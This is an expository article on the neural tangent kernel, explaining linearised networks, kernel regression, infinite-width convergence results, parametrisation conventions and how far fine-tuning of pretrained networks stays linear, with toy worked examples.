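# The Neural Tangent Kernel, Linearised Networks and How Closely They Match Fine-Tuning

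## Fine-tuning and models that are linear in their parameters

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a neural network changes as it trains. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced it in 2018 in a study of very wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, a network trains like a simpler model that is linear in its parameters. Researchers have since applied the idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network on a new task. Practical networks have finite width, and fine-tuning starts from trained parameters rather than random ones, so the infinite-width result does not establish whether the linear model describes fine-tuning in practice.

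### Weights, pretraining and the linear probe

A neural network is a function f(x; w), where x is an input such as an image or a sentence, and w is a list of numbers called weights or parameters, often millions or billions of them. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the right answers. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of each change.

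Pretraining is a long run of this kind on a large general dataset, such as the labelled photographs of ImageNet or a text corpus. Full fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights, w₀, on a smaller dataset for a new task, and can change every weight. A linear probe freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on the last-layer activations, the numbers that the network computes just before its output.

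The probe takes little compute to train, and it sometimes does better than full fine-tuning. In the experiments of *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on test data resembling the training data, against 82.9% for the probe. On ten test sets that differed from the training data, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and the probe 66.2%. However, a probe cannot change the activations it works with, so it cannot make up for information that the new task needs and the activations lack.

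### The linearised model

There is a way to let all the weights move and still have a linear model. A smooth function looks like a straight line close up, and the first-order Taylor expansion is the formula for that line. Applied to a network around its starting weights, it gives the linearised model:

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

The vector ∇f(x; w₀) contains the derivative of the output with respect to each weight, evaluated at the starting point w₀. These derivatives are the gradient features of x. They stay fixed throughout training because w₀ does not change.

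The model is linear in w, so moving twice as far from w₀ in the same direction changes the output by twice as much. It is not linear in x, because the gradient features are computed using the whole network, including its non-linear activation functions. f_lin can therefore be as complicated a function of an image as the original network.

The linear probe is a special case in which only the last layer trains. The network is already linear in the weights that change, so it is identical to its linearisation, as Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. The derivative of the output with respect to a last-layer weight is the activation which that weight multiplies. In *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, Mu, Liang and Li (2020) used this observation to build a classifier that combines the ordinary probe with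 a term linear in the gradient features of the network's upper layers. Linearisation therefore adds to a probe the first-order effect of changing the earlier layers.

### A worked example

Take a "network" with two weights, a and b, and the output f = a·b·x². Start from a = b = 2 and look at the input x = 1, where the output is 4. The derivative with respect to a is b·x², and the derivative with respect to b is a·x². Both equal 2 here, so at x = 1

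f_lin = 4 + 2·(change in a) + 2·(change in b).

Suppose the new task requires an output of 4.4. The two gradient features are equal, so training changes the two weights equally, and a change of 0.1 in each brings the linearised model's output to exactly 4.4. The real function at those weights gives 2.1 × 2.1 = 4.41. If the task instead requires an output of 8, training the linearised model changes each weight by 1, and the real function gives 3 × 3 = 9. In both cases the error is the product of the two weight changes, which is the term the Taylor expansion drops. When the required change in output grows tenfold, from 0.4 to 4, the error grows a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.

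For any input x, the linearised model is f_lin = 4x² + 2x²·(change in a + change in b). Doubling the weight changes doubles their effect on the output, whereas doubling x quadruples the output. A linear probe keeps b frozen at 2, so the real function becomes 2a·x², which is exactly linear in a.

Full fine-tuning of the real function reaches 8 at a = b = √8, about 2.83, so each weight moves by 0.83 instead of 1. The derivatives also rise from 2 to 2.83, whereas those of f_lin stay at 2. When the gradient features barely change during training, the linearised model is a good description of the network, and this is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. When they change substantially, the network is doing feature learning.

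### Kernels, and why the linearised model is one

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a similarity score, the inner product of some feature description of each. The NTK uses the gradient features for this:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀)

The kernel computed from a finite network, pretrained or not, is called the empirical NTK. In the toy example, the features of x are (2x², 2x²), so k(x, x′) = 8x²x′².

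Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, with one coefficient per example. Kernel ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared error plus a penalty, of strength σ, on large solutions.

Training the linearised model with squared loss comes to the same thing, and the reason takes only a few lines. Write v for the weight change w − w₀, and minimise the squared error on the training set plus σ times the squared length of v. Any part of v at right angles to all the training examples' gradient features would alter no training prediction and would only add to the penalty. The best v is therefore a weighted sum of those gradient features, with one coefficient per example. Substitute that sum into f_lin, and every gradient appears only in inner products with other gradients, that is, in the kernel.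 The solution is

f(x) = f(x; w₀) + k(x, X) (K + σI)⁻¹ (Y − f(X; w₀)),

where X and Y are the training inputs and targets, K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The ridge penalty is thus a penalty on distance from the starting weights, a correspondence that *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* (2020) also notes. One can solve the problem with a matrix as large as the number of weights or with one as large as the number of training examples. Maddox, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Adaptation with Linearized Neural Networks*, write out both forms, and for modern networks, which have far more weights than examples, the second is usually faster.

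Lee and colleagues give a closed form for the path that gradient descent follows on the linearised model without a penalty. The training error decays exponentially, fastest along the eigenvectors of K with the largest eigenvalues. If K is invertible, the formula above with σ = 0 gives the end point.

With a single training example at x = 1 and target 8, the kernel formula for the toy model gives 4x² + (8x²/8)·(8 − 4) = 8x², the same function as f_lin with each weight moved by 1. Adding a penalty of σ = 8 reduces the prediction at x = 1 to 6, halfway between the starting output of 4 and the target.

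The starting output f(x; w₀) is easy to overlook. Standard kernel regression leaves it out, and with σ = 8 the toy example's prediction would then be 4, halfway between zero and the target. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) omits this term from its kernel solution, although the fine-tuning it aims to describe has a penalty that pulls toward the pretrained model. The omission makes little difference for a network with a randomly initialised output layer, but it matters more when the pretrained network can already do part of the task.

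### What a linear model offers

With a squared loss and a penalty on distance from w₀, the linearised model has exactly one best setting of its weights, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate converges to it from any starting point. Full fine-tuning has no such guarantee. Maddox and colleagues describe it as liable to get stuck in local optima, where no small change to the weights helps even though better settings exist.

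One can also compute what each piece of data does. Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2020), in *LQF*, a method for training linearised image classifiers, ask how a prediction on a test input would change if a given training example had been absent. For their model the answer is approximately the product

e · g_test · (F + λI)⁻¹ g,

where e is the (scaled) error on that example, g and g_test are the gradient features of the example and of the test input, F is the curvature of the loss and λ is the strength of the penalty. No retraining is necessary. The matrix F has a row for every weight, so in practice they approximate its inverse. The same property makes it easier to combine models or to remove the influence of particular data, and *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (2023) builds linearised transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with those uses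 in mind.

None of this is much use if the linear model performs badly, or if people apply its mathematics to a network for which it does not hold.

### Four procedures that share one kernel

Papers on this subject use "linearisation" and "the NTK regime" for several different things. Four procedures need separate names.

*Full fine-tuning* trains the real network, while *linearised fine-tuning* trains f_lin on the new task from the same starting weights. Linearised fine-tuning does not require storing gradient features, because a single modified forward pass computes their product with the weight change, as Mu and colleagues showed.

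*Post-hoc linearisation* puts the weight change from full fine-tuning into f_lin, without further training, to measure how much of the gain remains. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) use both this and linearised fine-tuning in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, and stress that the results differ. Both methods have the same kernel, but only linearised fine-tuning optimises the weight change for the linear model.

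*Regression on the empirical NTK* solves for one coefficient per training example instead of solving for the weights. It agrees with linearised fine-tuning under squared loss, plain gradient descent and a matching penalty or stopping time. These conditions often fail in practice, because classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, which has no closed-form solution here, and often with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient. Kernel computations also involve shortcuts. For example, *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) replaces the full kernel, which has an entry for every pair of examples and every pair of classes, with a smaller kernel that all the classes share.

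The toy shows where the four part company. These are the outputs at x = 1, with no ridge penalty.

| Procedure | What training adjusts | Target 4.4 | Target 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | weights of the real function | 4.40 | 8.00 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | weights of f_lin | 4.40 | 8.00 |
| Post-hoc linearisation | nothing further; f_lin receives the weight change from full fine-tuning | 4.39 | 7.31 |
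| Regression on the empirical NTK | one coefficient per training example | 4.40 | 8.00 |

### Accuracy and linearity

Researchers study two questions about fine-tuning and the NTK. The accuracy question is whether a linear model, trained by linearised fine-tuning or kernel regression, is as accurate as a fully fine-tuned network. The linearity question is whether full fine-tuning stays close to the linear model, and the kernel therefore describes how the real network trained.

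In the toy model with target 8, full and linearised fine-tuning end at the same function, 8x², so their outputs agree on every test input. But full fine-tuning was not linear: the kernel doubled during training, from 8x²x′² to 16x²x′², and post-hoc linearisation recovers only 83% of the gain. Equal scores therefore show that the gradient features are enough to solve the task, but not that the real network solved it in the same way.

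In real networks too, a kernel can score close to fine-tuning even when the fine-tuning is not linear. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, say that training shows "kernel behavior" only if the first-order expansion approximates the change in the output and the gradient features stay roughly as they were before training. They call a kernel score comparable to fine-tuning "necessary but not sufficient" for this. On AG News, a news-topic classification task, their kernel scored consistently close to fine-tuning with Adam, but the fine-tuning did not show kernel behaviour. Their explanation is that a very small learning rate would probably solve the task linearly, but the search for the best-scoring rate picked a larger one. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found a similar split in CLIP, a model that links images and text. Linearised fine-tuning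 came close to full fine-tuning on most of their tasks, but post-hoc linearisation fell well short.

Passing the linearity tests researchers use does not guarantee that the linearised model f_lin will be as accurate as the fine-tuned network. If a run stayed perfectly linear, f_lin trained with the same loss, optimiser and number of steps would make the same predictions. But measured linearity is a matter of degree. Malladi and colleagues count the linear approximation as holding when post-hoc linearisation recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, which leaves room for a large gap in score.

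One can also force training to stay near the linear model, but this can lower accuracy. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which trains only a low-rank change to chosen weight matrices, and added a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, their strongest penalty cut the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearised models from 1.47 to 1.06, and accuracy fell from 79.7% to 74.6%. With milder penalties, accuracy varied little with how linear the training was. On SST-2, which classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the distance ranged from 2.30 to 3.40 while accuracy stayed between 91.2% and 93.0%, so accuracy is poor evidence of linearity.

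Many papers nevertheless treat linearity as settled. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) states that fine-tuning pretrained models largely stays where the linear approximation holds, a claim that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had tested in CLIP and found to be false. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) is more careful. It defines the "NTK regime" as the setting in which the approximation holds, and cites empirical support for it in pretrained language models. The approximation has been proved to hold for infinitely wide networks that start from random weights.

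## What theory proves about very wide networks

The proof for infinitely wide networks tracks the outputs on the training examples instead of the weights, which change in complicated ways in a large network. The outputs follow a short equation that contains the NTK.

### How the kernel arises from gradient descent

Suppose the steps of gradient descent are so small that training becomes a smooth motion in time, known as gradient flow. The weights then move at the rate dw/dt = −η∇L(w), where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs on the training examples x₁, …, x_m. By the chain rule, its gradient is a sum of those examples' gradient features at the current weights, each multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that example's output. The output on any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x; w) · dw/dt, so

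df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) · ∂L/∂f(xᵢ).

For all the training outputs together, this becomes

df(X)/dt = −η K · ∂L/∂f(X).

The training outputs change at a rate equal to minus the learning rate times the kernel matrix times the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. Each training example affects the output at an input x in proportion to the kernel's value for that example and x.

This equation is exact for a network of any width, but K is the kernel at the current weights, so it can change as the weights change. In the toy example f = a·b·x², the kernel at x = 1 rose from 8 to 16 during training. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) derives an equation for the kernel's rate of change. It involves second derivatives of the network, combined in a new quantity that depends on three inputs. The rate of change of that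 quantity depends on four inputs, and so on without end. The equation for the outputs is easy to solve only if K stays constant.

### Two results at infinite width

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved the constancy of K in *Neural Tangent Kernel* for fully connected networks, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. The width is the number of units in a hidden layer. Their networks start with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1, and each layer divides its weighted sum by the square root of the number of units feeding it.

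Their first result concerns the kernel before training. In a finite network the kernel is random, because the weights are. As the hidden layers grow, it converges to a fixed function of the two inputs, which depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. A network with one hidden layer of n units and no biases shows why:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(uⱼ · x)

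Here uⱼ is the vector of weights going into unit j, aⱼ is the weight going out of it, and φ is the activation function. Its kernel is

k(x, x′) = (1/n) Σⱼ φ(uⱼ·x) φ(uⱼ·x′) + (x·x′) (1/n) Σⱼ aⱼ² φ′(uⱼ·x) φ′(uⱼ·x′).

The first sum comes from the output weights and would, on its own, be the kernel of a linear probe. The second comes from the hidden layer's weights. Both are averages over n independent units, so by the law of large numbers they converge to their expected values as n grows. Jacot and colleagues extend the argument to deeper networks one layer at a time.

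For some activation functions the limit has an explicit formula. With the ReLU, φ(z) = max(z, 0), the formulas that Lee and colleagues list give, for two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ,

k(x, x′) = [sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ] / 2π.

This kernel depends only on the angle between the two inputs and is computed without any data. The similarity is 1 for identical inputs, 0.47 at 60 degrees, 0.16 at a right angle and 0 for opposite inputs.

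The second result is that this kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width, at every moment up to any fixed time T. The proof requires the training error, added up over time, to stay bounded. With squared loss it does, because the error only shrinks. The proof also takes the widths to infinity one layer at a time, and it assumes an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which rules out the ReLU. Jacot and colleagues say that the smoothness assumption does not seem strictly necessary, and they used the ReLU in their experiments.

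One of those experiments compared the kernels of four-layer networks of width 500 and width 10,000, using ten random initialisations of each. The average kernel was very similar at the two widths, but the kernel varied less between initialisations at width 10,000. After 200 training steps, the narrower networks' kernels had visibly grown, while the wider networks' kernels had stayed almost fixed.

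If K is constant, the network's outputs obey the same equation as those of the linearised model f_lin, so an infinitely wide network trains exactly like its linearisation. It does no feature learning, since its gradient features never change. The hidden layers still contribute because, although each hidden unit's activation changes by a vanishing amount, there are so many units that together they change the output.

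### Why width makes the network nearly linear

A rough estimate for the one-hidden-layer network shows how all the weights can train while the network stays nearly linear. The derivative of the output with respect to aⱼ is φ(uⱼ·x)/√n, and the derivatives with respect to uⱼ have the same factor of 1/√n. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its derivative, so over a whole training run each weight moves by about 1/√n, while its size is about 1.

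For a fixed number of inputs, the number of weights is proportional to the width n. Training moves each weight by about 1/√n, and the output's derivative with respect to each weight is also about 1/√n, so each weight changes the output by about 1/n. Together, the weights change it by about 1, which is enough to fit the labels.

The linearised model drops the second-order term, which involves pairs of weights. Second derivatives also have the factor 1/√n, and they are zero unless both weights belong to the same unit, so only about n pairs contribute. Each contributes about 1/√n × (1/√n)², for a total of n × n^(−3/2) = 1/√n. The linearised model's error is therefore roughly 0.1 at width 100 and 0.01 at width 10,000, when the output changes by about 1.

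In the toy example, summing n copies of a·b and dividing by √n gives f = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ at x = 1. If every weight starts at 1, training the linearised model to raise the output by 1 moves each weight by 1/(2√n). At the new weights, the real output has risen by 1 + 1/(4√n), which is 1.25 for a single copy, 1.025 for 100 copies and 1.0025 for 10,000.

If half of the copies start with a = −1 instead, their second-order errors have the opposite sign and the total error is exactly zero. With random starting weights, the errors partly cancel in the same way, so 1/√n is a cautious estimate. Lee and colleagues measured a change in the kernel during training that was closer to 1/n.

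The count depends on every weight moving only a little. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, calculates that if every unit moved by an amount of order 1, the second-order term could be as large as √n. A wide network behaves linearly because it can fit the data without any weight moving far, not because it is intrinsically close to linear.

### A training run solved by formula

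With a constant kernel and squared loss (half the sum of the squared errors), the equation for the outputs has an exact solution. The training outputs at time t are

f_t(X) = Y + e^(−ηKt) (f₀(X) − Y),

where f₀ is the network before training and e^(−ηKt) is a matrix exponential. For a new input x, the output is

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) (Y − f₀(X)).

The component of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor e^(−ηλt), independently of the other components.

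Take two training examples with the kernel matrix K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], labels (1, 0), starting outputs of 0 and η = 1. Each example has similarity 2 to itself and 1 to the other. The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. The labels split equally between them, since (1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1). The outputs at time t are therefore

½(1 − e^(−3t)) (1, 1) + ½(1 − e^(−t)) (1, −1).

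At t = 1 the first part is 95% complete and the second 63% complete. The outputs are 0.475 + 0.316 ≈ 0.79 and 0.475 − 0.316 ≈ 0.16.

| Time | Output on example 1 (label 1) | Output on example 2 (label 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The second output begins at its correct value, rises to about 0.19 and then falls back. Fitting the first example also raises the second output because the two examples are similar, and the network takes longer to learn the difference between them. A new input with similarity 1 to each example would have an output of 0.32 at t = 1 and 1/3 at the end of training.

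At t = 1, 5% of the error would remain with labels (1, 1) and 37% with labels (1, −1). Alignment is the extent to which the labels lie along the directions with large eigenvalues, and it determines how fast the model learns a task. On real data, the kernel's eigenvalues can be very unequal. For 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues computed a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457, whose eigenvector is almost a constant function, and a second of 0.00108. A very wide network would therefore learn the overall level of the target about 40 times faster than anything else. Jacot and colleagues suggest that this difference in speed is a reason to stop training early, because the directions with small eigenvalues tend to be noisier.

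The formula also accounts for random initialisation. Infinitely wide networks begin as random functions, and two that start differently will still differ after training, except on the training examples. Jacot and colleagues show that the average prediction over random starts equals that of kernel regression with no penalty, and that individual predictions are normally distributed around this average.

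### How close a finite network stays

Jacot and colleagues' result holds in the limit and does not give the size of the error at a given width. Lee and colleagues proved a rate. Give every hidden layer the same width n, and let λ_min and λ_max be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel matrix on the training inputs, with λ_min above zero. Train with squared loss, using all the data at every step, with a learning rate below

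η_critical = 2 / (λ_min + λ_max).

Then, for large enough n, the network's output on any input of length at most 1 stays within a constant times 1/√n of the linearised model's output at every step of training. The kernel matrix also stays within a constant times 1/√n of its initial value. Both bounds hold with probability as close to 1 as desired over the random initialisation. The theorem holds in both the NTK and standard parametrisations, but the standard one requires a learning rate proportional to 1/n.

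The critical learning rate arises because gradient descent takes finite steps. One step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, whereas gradient flow shrinks it smoothly. The kernel in the example has η_critical = 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5. At a rate of 0.1, ten steps give outputs of 0.81 and 0.16, close to the gradient-flow answer. At a rate of 1, the error along (1, 1) is multiplied by −2 at every step and grows without limit. In a real wide network, rates above the critical one can lead to what Bahri and colleagues call "catapult" dynamics, in which the network learns quite differently from the kernel limit.

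The proof has to avoid a circular argument. The kernel stays near its starting value if the weights move little, the weights move little if the training error falls fast, and the error falls fast if the kernel stays near its starting value. For gradient flow, Lee and colleagues consider the first moment at which the weights would leave a small ball around their start. Until then, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above a third of λ_min, so the error decays exponentially and the weights travel too short a distance to reach the edge of the ball, which means they never leave it. A standard inequality for differential equations then shows that, because the kernel changes little, the outputs of the network and its linearisation stay close.

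In November 2026 Zhu published a version of the convergence argument that the proof assistant Lean had checked step by step, for networks with one hidden layer and the tanh activation function. The theorem needs between 2.5 and 5.4 quadrillion hidden units for 16 training examples, and between 10 and 55 quadrillion for 32. These widths are sufficient but not necessary, and Lee and colleagues found close agreement with the linear model in networks with a few thousand units per layer. But no practical network comes near to meeting the theorem's "large enough n" condition, so the 1/√n rate is a rule of thumb for the networks people use, not a guarantee.

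### What the theorem assumes, and what later work adds

The starting weights must be random and independent. They must also vary enough for λ_min to be above zero, which means that no row of the kernel matrix is a linear combination of the others. Zhu shows how this can fail with a tanh network in which every hidden unit starts with zero incoming weights and bias. The kernel matrix then contains only the inner products of the inputs. This is the kernel of a linear model, which cannot fit arbitrary labels when there are more examples than input dimensions.

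The training set stays fixed while the width grows. Zhu's width condition rises with roughly the fourth power of the number of examples if λ_min stays the same, so doubling the data would require about 16 times the width. In practice, λ_min tends to be smaller for larger datasets, which raises the required width further.

This result assumes squared-error loss. With cross-entropy, the outputs can keep growing as training continues, so a bound that holds for all time is harder to prove. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) extends the result to a class of convex losses. It proves that, under its assumptions, the network stays within a constant times (log n)^c/√n of its linearisation throughout training, for some constant c. This is almost the same rate as for squared loss.

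The theory also holds depth fixed as width grows, which matters because errors accumulate from layer to layer. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) finds that the leading finite-width corrections scale with depth divided by width. Bahri and colleagues work out a simple case exactly, a randomly initialised deep network without activation functions. Relative to its infinite-width value, the average fourth power of a unit's value grows by a factor of (1 + 2/n) per layer, where n is the width. At width 1,000 the excess is 2% after 10 layers and 22% after 100. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) shows that if depth and width grow in a fixed ratio, the kernel of a ReLU network is still random at initialisation and changes during training, however large the network is. The paper conjectures that a small but non-zero ratio gives a regime of "weak feature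 learning".

Other work calculates how a wide but finite network departs from the linear model. The kernel follows an infinite chain of equations, which can be cut off because the later quantities are smaller. At width n, the quantities that depend on three and four inputs are of order 1/n, and the next ones are of order 1/n². Bahri and colleagues drop the 1/n² quantities and obtain the leading correction to training. The corrected kernel changes during training, and according to *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025), these corrections are neither constant nor deterministic. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025), which studies networks with one hidden layer, describes error bounds with explicit constants as scarce.

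In a finite network of width n, random initialisation makes the kernel differ from the infinite-width kernel by about 1/√n. In Lee and colleagues' measurements, training then moved the kernel by only about 1/n. The empirical NTK, computed at initialisation, therefore predicts training better than the infinite-width formula does.

### Why the theorem does not cover pretrained networks

Fine-tuning breaks the theorem's assumption of a random start, and a large width does not make up for this. The theorem holds for all but a small fraction of random draws of the weights. Pretrained weights are not a random draw, so they could be among the exceptions. The steps of the proof also lose their justification. The law of large numbers applies to the kernel because the hidden units are independent, but pretraining adjusts all of them to the same data. The count that led to 1/√n assumes that many units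 contribute about equally, which may not be true after pretraining.

The sum of n copies of a·b shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, and pretraining has left one with a = b = 10 and the others at zero. The output is 10 × 10/100 = 1. To raise the output by 1, the linearised model moves the two non-zero weights from 10 to 15, because the derivatives with respect to the other weights are zero. The real output at the new weights is 15 × 15/100 = 2.25, an increase of 1.25. This is the same error as with a single copy, although the network is 10,000 units wide. With the weights spread evenly, the increase was 1.0025.

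If the theorem also applied to pretraining, then in the infinite-width limit pretraining would leave the kernel unchanged from random initialisation. For the ReLU network above, the similarity of two images would still depend only on the angle between them, however many images the network had trained on. Pretraining would help a new task only through the starting output f(x; w₀), and the last-layer activations would be no more useful to a linear probe than they were at random initialisation. A network whose pretrained features are better than random ones is therefore outside the regime the theorem describes.

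A network can change its features a great deal in pretraining and very little afterwards, so feature learning in pretraining does not show that fine-tuning is non-linear. Lee and colleagues note that their proof extends to other architectures if the kernel converges to a limit with no zero eigenvalues and the gradient features change slowly near the starting weights. The kernel of a single pretrained network has no limit to converge to, but it does have a smallest eigenvalue, and the network's gradient features change at some rate around w₀. Whether or not the starting weights are random, the error of the linearised model is at most half the squared distance that the weights move times the largest second derivative along the way. For a pretrained network, width alone does not determine either that distance or the second derivative.

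## How parametrisation and scale decide whether training stays linear

A very wide network trains almost linearly because each weight moves only a little. How far a weight moves depends on the size of the random starting weights, the learning rate and any fixed factors inside the network. There are several conventions for setting these. Some only change the units of the weights, but others change the network itself, and in one family of these the gradient features keep changing during training however wide the network is.

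### Two ways to write the same layer

A layer multiplies its n input activations by a weight matrix W. In the standard parametrisation, training adjusts the entries of W directly. These entries start as independent random numbers with variance σ²/n, where σ is a constant that does not depend on the width n. (In this section σ is not the strength of a ridge penalty.) Each output is a sum of n terms, so dividing the variance by n keeps the outputs at about the same size at every width.

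The NTK parametrisation takes the width out of the random draw and puts it into the layer:

W = (σ/√n) · ω

The entries of ω start with variance 1, and training adjusts ω instead of W. The two networks start as the same random function. They train differently because a change of 1 in an entry of ω changes the corresponding entry of W by only σ/√n. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂ω = (σ/√n) · ∂f/∂W.

The NTK sums products of two such derivatives, so the change of convention multiplies this layer's part of the kernel by σ²/n:

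k_ω(x, x′) = (σ²/n) · k_W(x, x′)

Gradient descent at rate η changes ω by −η ∂L/∂ω, which equals −η(σ/√n) ∂L/∂W. Multiplying by σ/√n again gives the resulting change in W:

ΔW = −(ησ²/n) · ∂L/∂W

Training ω at rate η is therefore the same as training W at rate ησ²/n. This holds exactly at any width and step size. At the same learning rate, the two networks follow different training paths, as Jin and Montúfar (2020) point out in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*.

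The conversion is different for Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. This cancels one of the two factors of σ/√n, so the equivalent learning rate for W is ησ/√n.

### One learning rate for every width

In the standard parametrisation, a network with one hidden layer of width n is f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(uⱼ · x). The derivative with respect to aⱼ is φ(uⱼ · x). Its size does not depend on n, and there are n such derivatives, so the kernel grows in proportion to n. The largest stable learning rate is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, so it falls as 1/n.

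Suppose the largest eigenvalue in the NTK parametrisation is 4 and σ is 1. The limit on the learning rate is then 0.5 at every width. In the standard parametrisation, the eigenvalue is about 400 at width 100 and 40,000 at width 10,000, so the limit falls from 0.005 to 0.00005.

Park, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, where they trained image classifiers of many widths. They ran most of their experiments in the NTK parametrisation because it let them train a whole family of networks at a single learning rate without numerical instability.

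Because of the conversion above, the wide-network theorem also holds in the standard parametrisation, with a learning rate of η₀/n. Lee and colleagues also tested this by training a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units on 256 examples, in the standard parametrisation, at a learning rate of 0.005/2,048, or about 0.0000024. Its outputs were nearly identical to those of the linearised model. They conclude that linearity comes from the width, not the parametrisation.

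In the standard parametrisation, the learning rate has to shrink as η₀/n to keep training stable as the width n grows, so this scaling is not an extra condition imposed to keep the weights still. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper that classifies ways of scaling a network with its width, likewise finds that the standard parametrisation learns no features in the infinite-width limit.

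### Layers that a single rate leaves behind

The two parametrisations are equivalent if the learning rate is converted separately for each layer. The rate in the standard parametrisation is the NTK rate divided by the number of inputs to the layer, which is the width n for most layers but the input dimension d for the first. Biases need no conversion. Lee and colleagues' proof instead gives every parameter the same rate, η₀/n. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) show in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* that the first layer then trains at only d/n times its rate in the NTK parametrisation, and the biases at 1/n times theirs. Both fractions go to zero as the width grows.

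In the network with one hidden layer, the output weights contribute a term of order n to the standard kernel, and the hidden weights contribute a term of order 1. With a learning rate of η₀/n, the output weights' term stays a fixed size as n grows, while the hidden weights' term shrinks to zero. At infinite width, this network trains only its last layer, so it is a linear probe on random features. Using η₀/d for the first layer, η₀ for the biases and η₀/n for the other weights reproduces NTK training exactly. A rate of η₀/n for the first layer is a fraction d/n of this corrected rate, which for the 784-pixel digits of MNIST is 0.38 at width 2,048 and 0.08 at width 10,000.

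Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues (2020), in *On the Infinite Width Limit of Neural Networks with a Standard Parameterization*, object to both the standard and NTK parametrisations. Under the standard parametrisation, the kernel diverges as the width grows. The NTK parametrisation gives a finite limit but loses a property of ordinary finite networks, in which a layer with more inputs contributes more to the kernel and so accounts for more of the learning. The widths cancel in the NTK parametrisation, so a network with layers of 100 and 1,000 units has the same limit as one with equal layers.

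Their correction sets the width to s·N, where N is the real network's width, and takes s to infinity. The layer computes (1/√s)·W·y + b, where y is the vector of incoming activations, b is the bias, and the entries of W have variance σ²/N. When s = 1, this is exactly the standard network. In the limit, a layer's weights contribute N·K to the kernel, where K measures the similarity of the incoming activations, compared with σ²·K in the NTK parametrisation.

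On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled photographs, the two kernels had very similar errors for fully connected, convolutional and residual architectures, with training sets of 80 to 8,000 images. The corrected kernel could do better than the NTK version for a fully connected network with five hidden layers, but only after careful tuning of the layer widths N.

### Lazy training and the scale of the output

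Neither parametrisation explains why a network is close to linear. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) traces this closeness to the scale of the model's output and gives a way to estimate how close to linear any smooth model is, without reference to width.

Suppose the linearised model fits the target exactly. It has to change the output by the initial error, so the weights move a distance of about the initial error divided by the length of the gradient. Over that distance, the gradient itself changes by at most the distance times the curvature, which is the largest second derivative of the output in any direction. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives the relative change in the gradient features:

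laziness ratio = initial error × curvature ÷ (length of gradient)²

Chizat and colleagues derive this formula by comparing the relative fall in the loss with the relative change in the gradient over one small step of gradient descent. For training to be lazy, the change in the gradient must be much smaller than the fall in the loss. For squared loss, they prove that the ratio of these two changes controls how far training departs from that of the linearised model.

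In the toy example f = a·b·x² at x = 1, the gradient with respect to (a, b) is (b, a) and the curvature is 1. At a = b = 2, the squared length of the gradient is 8, so for an output change of 0.4 the ratio is 0.4 × 1 ÷ 8 = 0.05. In the linearised model, each weight rises by 0.1 to produce this change. The gradient features then rise from 2 to 2.1, a 5% increase that matches the ratio.

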